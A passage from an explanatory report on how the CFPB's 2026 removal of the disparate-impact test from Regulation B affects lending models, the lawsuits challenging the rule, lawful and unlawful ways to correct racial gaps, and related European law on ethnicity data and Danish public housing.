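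Under the test, a practice could be unlawful if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet as well through a practice with a smaller disparity. The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a rule might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it was probably lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

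The toy city's lender would have found its cut-off of 60 easier to defend than its use of tract averages. Checking payslips would meet the lender's business need better and with a smaller disparity, unless they were impractical to collect.

*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a CFPB rule issued on April 22 and in force since July 21, amended Regulation B to state that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Under the rule, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they function as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that characteristic.

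For the inputs discussed in earlier sections, the likely results under Regulation B are as follows:

| Input to a lending model | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Racial share of the tract | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Radio audience, added to replace the share | Unlawful | Unlawful if someone can prove the intent |
| Radio audience, selected by software for accuracy | Open to challenge | Probably lawful |
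| Tract number | Open to challenge | Probably lawful |
| Rent | Open to challenge, but easier to justify | Probably lawful |

The two radio rows describe the same column and the same predictions. They differ only in the reason for including the column, which an applicant who was refused a loan is unlikely to know. The complaint against SouthEast Bank depended on the unequal results of a rule the bank applied to everyone, so a similar complaint under ECOA would now need evidence of intent.

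The law is also unclear about a lender that learns of a proxy and keeps it. Suppose an audit shows that the radio audience matters only because it tracks race, but the lender keeps it because it improves accuracy. In a 1979 constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, which overwhelmingly benefited men, the Supreme Court held that knowing about an unequal effect isn't the same as intending it. A court could apply that reasoning to the lender, or it could treat the decision to keep a column with no other purpose as evidence of intent. A lender that never audits its model avoids creating such evidence, so the new rule may discourage audits.

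Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, and to state that statistical imbalances alone don't prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined both because it considered the first too detailed for a regulation and left the second to the courts.

### The dispute over what Congress wrote

The CFPB reviewed Regulation B after an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but the bureau's main argument is about the wording of ECOA.

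The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under several other laws, and has looked for wording about an action's effects. The employment law in *Griggs* covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court relied on a similar phrase in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race. The CFPB reads this as a ban on disparate treatment alone.

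The best textual reply is based on another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home loans. It forbids discrimination "because of race" and also does not mention effects, yet the Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. ECOA has very similar wording and covers a closely related subject.

The CFPB answers that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if using neutral factors could never break the law. ECOA's exemptions instead allow practices such as asking about age or marital status, which might otherwise count as disparate treatment. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. As the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote, Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first passed section 805, and the Court explained its reading of the section only briefly.

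Critics also point to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the provision may refer to degrees of intent, from recklessness to malice.

The act's history favours the critics. When Congress added race to ECOA in 1976, a Senate report stated that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board relied on such reports when it adopted the effects test. Commenters added that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB responds that committee reports aren't law and that the failure of a later bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress enacted.

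The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though neither analysed the statute's text closely and the Supreme Court vacated one of the judgments on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the question.

The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB worries that fear of liability makes lenders consider race and avoid new methods that could widen access to credit. It says liability could also burden developers of AI lending models. Consumer advocates objected in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the agency could not give "a single concrete example" of the harms it wanted to prevent. They and others argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a decision is automated.

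The examples in this report support the critics on that last point. In the four-tract city, least squares tripled the weight on rent when the racial share was left out, although nobody intended it. A test for intent alone can't detect this. That is a reason to have an effects test, but it doesn't show that Congress put one in ECOA.

### The lawsuits against the new rule

Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, DC. The companies have a commercial stake in the outcome because, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains, they sell lenders statistical work, software and advice on fair-lending compliance.

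The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread ECOA, exceeded its powers, gave inadequate reasons and failed to follow the required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) notes a separate claim that the rule is invalid because of how the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, was appointed. If that claim succeeded, the court could strike down the rule without deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

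The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. The suit challenges the changes to disparate impact and to two other longstanding protections in Regulation B, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day.

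A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people refused loans in the meantime. ECOA protects lenders who follow the CFPB's official interpretations in good faith, even if a court later finds those interpretations invalid. Striking down the rule would put the effects test back into Regulation B, but a lender accused of disparate impact could still argue that the act itself doesn't allow the claim.

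### Where effects still matter

Many lenders can't ignore disparate impact, because they must comply with the Fair Housing Act and state fair-lending laws as well as ECOA. The CFPB said its changes to Regulation B would have a limited effect for this reason. A mortgage lender whose model relies on tract averages could therefore lose a disparate-impact case even if it complies with the new rule.

A disparate-impact case is difficult to win. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify the policy that causes a disparity, and held that a statistical gap alone isn't enough. If the policy is a formula, it is easier to show that it causes the disparity, because an expert with access to the formula can change one input and measure the result. Without access, an applicant would have to work from outcomes, as ProPublica did with car insurance.

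In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation, which sets the government's standard method for proving and defending against these claims. Removing it wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so only Congress or the Court can end them.

Some car dealers are subject to a version of Regulation B that conflicts with the CFPB's. Congress transferred most responsibility for ECOA to the CFPB in 2011 but left the Federal Reserve Board in charge of rules for many car dealers. The Board's version, in Lexaris' *12 CFR Part 202*, still has a footnote stating that Congress intended an effects test. A dealer who arranges a loan and the bank that provides it may therefore be subject to regulations that interpret the same act in opposite ways.

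States can set stricter standards. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has asked a federal court to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the association is right, a lender that corrects a racial gap in approvals to comply with the state rule could break federal law.

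### When correcting a gap is unlawful

The association's argument is strong against some corrections and weak against others. In version one of the toy city, a lender could narrow the approval gap by setting a cut-off of 50 for group B and 60 for group A. Two applicants with the same predicted income could then get different decisions because of their race, which is disparate treatment under ECOA. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to equalize approval rates, but for an American lender they are the correction most clearly against the law.

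The same lender could replace tract averages with payslips for every applicant, without needing to know anyone's race. The gap would narrow because the lender would make fewer mistakes.

Most corrections are somewhere between these two. The law on them is unsettled, but the likely position of a private American lender is this:

| Response to a racial gap | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Measure it | Lawful, within the limits on collecting race data |
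| Replace tract averages with payslips | Lawful |
| Choose the model with the smaller gap from several that don't use race | Disputed |
| Fit the model with race, then hold race at its mean | Uncertain |
| Give each race its own cut-off | Unlawful |

The third option could be challenged under the new Regulation B, which covers intentional proxies that advantage people as well as those that disadvantage them. If a lender picks an input because it will raise approvals for Black applicants, a rejected white applicant could argue that the input is such a proxy, though supporters can say that the chosen model treats everyone alike. Pope and Sydnor's method, in the fourth row, is legally difficult because it still uses race to fit the model.

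Opponents of race-conscious correction rely heavily on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had considered applicants' race in admissions. The Court held that equal protection can't mean one thing for one person and something else for another. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability creates the same problem, because lenders have to check their results by race and may then change their policies to balance those results.

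Critics reply that the 2023 case wasn't about disparate impact, and that a college has a fixed number of places but a bank doesn't have a fixed number of loans. This is only partly persuasive, because a lender with a limited budget does have to choose between applicants. Similarly, in the simulations of pretrial release, freeing more Black defendants meant freeing fewer white ones. A stronger reply is that many corrections never treat an applicant differently because of race.

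Timing may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because hardly any minority candidates had scored high enough. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. But the Court accepted that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. *Ricci* was about jobs, but by analogy a lender is safer comparing models before using any than changing decisions after it sees who was refused.

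The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, not private lenders. Lenders must still comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Section 1981, an 1866 law that prohibits racial discrimination in contracts. In National Mortgage Professional, the commentator Morenoff advises lenders to presume that every race-based contract decision is illegal.

### Programmes for particular groups or places

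Until 2026, ECOA's rules allowed some openly race-conscious lending. A bank could set up a special programme for people who probably wouldn't get credit under its usual standards, and require them to share a characteristic such as race. The CFPB's new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. That ban doesn't apply to programmes run by non-profit organizations for their members or for disadvantaged people, or to those authorized by federal or state law. Even these may face challenges under other laws. LexBlog notes that the Fair Housing Act has no express exception for them.

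It would be very risky for a bank to use the race of a neighbourhood's residents in place of the applicant's, for instance by offering cheaper loans in tracts where most residents are Black. The new ban mentions only the race "of the applicant", but Regulation B also treats the race of an applicant's neighbours as a prohibited basis. A lender who chose the tracts to help Black borrowers would also be using a proxy with the intention of advantaging them. A programme for low-income tracts would be much safer, provided the bank really chose them for their incomes.

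Public bodies face a similar problem when they allocate aid. In guidance issued in July 2025, the Justice Department warned organizations that receive federal funds, including many local governments, against choosing neutral criteria as substitutes for race. One of its examples is targeting areas because of their racial composition. The guidance isn't law, but ignoring it could lead to an investigation or put funding at risk.

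A council that ranked tracts by racial share to decide where to open a job centre would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. It could rank them by unemployment instead and might choose many of the same tracts. Ranking by rent could miss a poor tract, as in the four-tract city, but measuring residents' incomes or unemployment directly would be a safer way to fix that than using racial shares.

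### Ethnicity data and housing in Europe

European law generally treats data on ethnicity as sensitive, which makes audits difficult there too. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, made an exception for high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Their developers could process ethnicity data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't suffice. They also had to restrict access to the ethnicity data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The exception didn't make ethnicity an acceptable reason to refuse someone a loan.

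The European case closest to the subject of racial shares concerns Danish public housing. Danish law classifies large housing estates partly by their residents' employment, education, criminal convictions and income. A disadvantaged estate goes on a stricter list if more than 50% of its residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Once an estate has been on that list for five years, its housing association must plan to reduce ordinary family public housing to at most 40% of the estate's homes, for example by selling or demolishing buildings.

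Two estates with equally poor residents can therefore face different consequences because their population shares differ. Tenants challenged the law after their housing association ended their leases. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a law may discriminate, directly or indirectly, on the basis of ethnic origin, and left the Danish court to decide whether this one does.

A tenant of Danish descent who loses a home because of the neighbours' origins is in a similar position to the white resident of a mostly Black tract. The Danish threshold differs from a regression weight because a small change in an estate's composition can have a large effect. If the share rises from 49% to 51%, tenants could eventually lose their homes.
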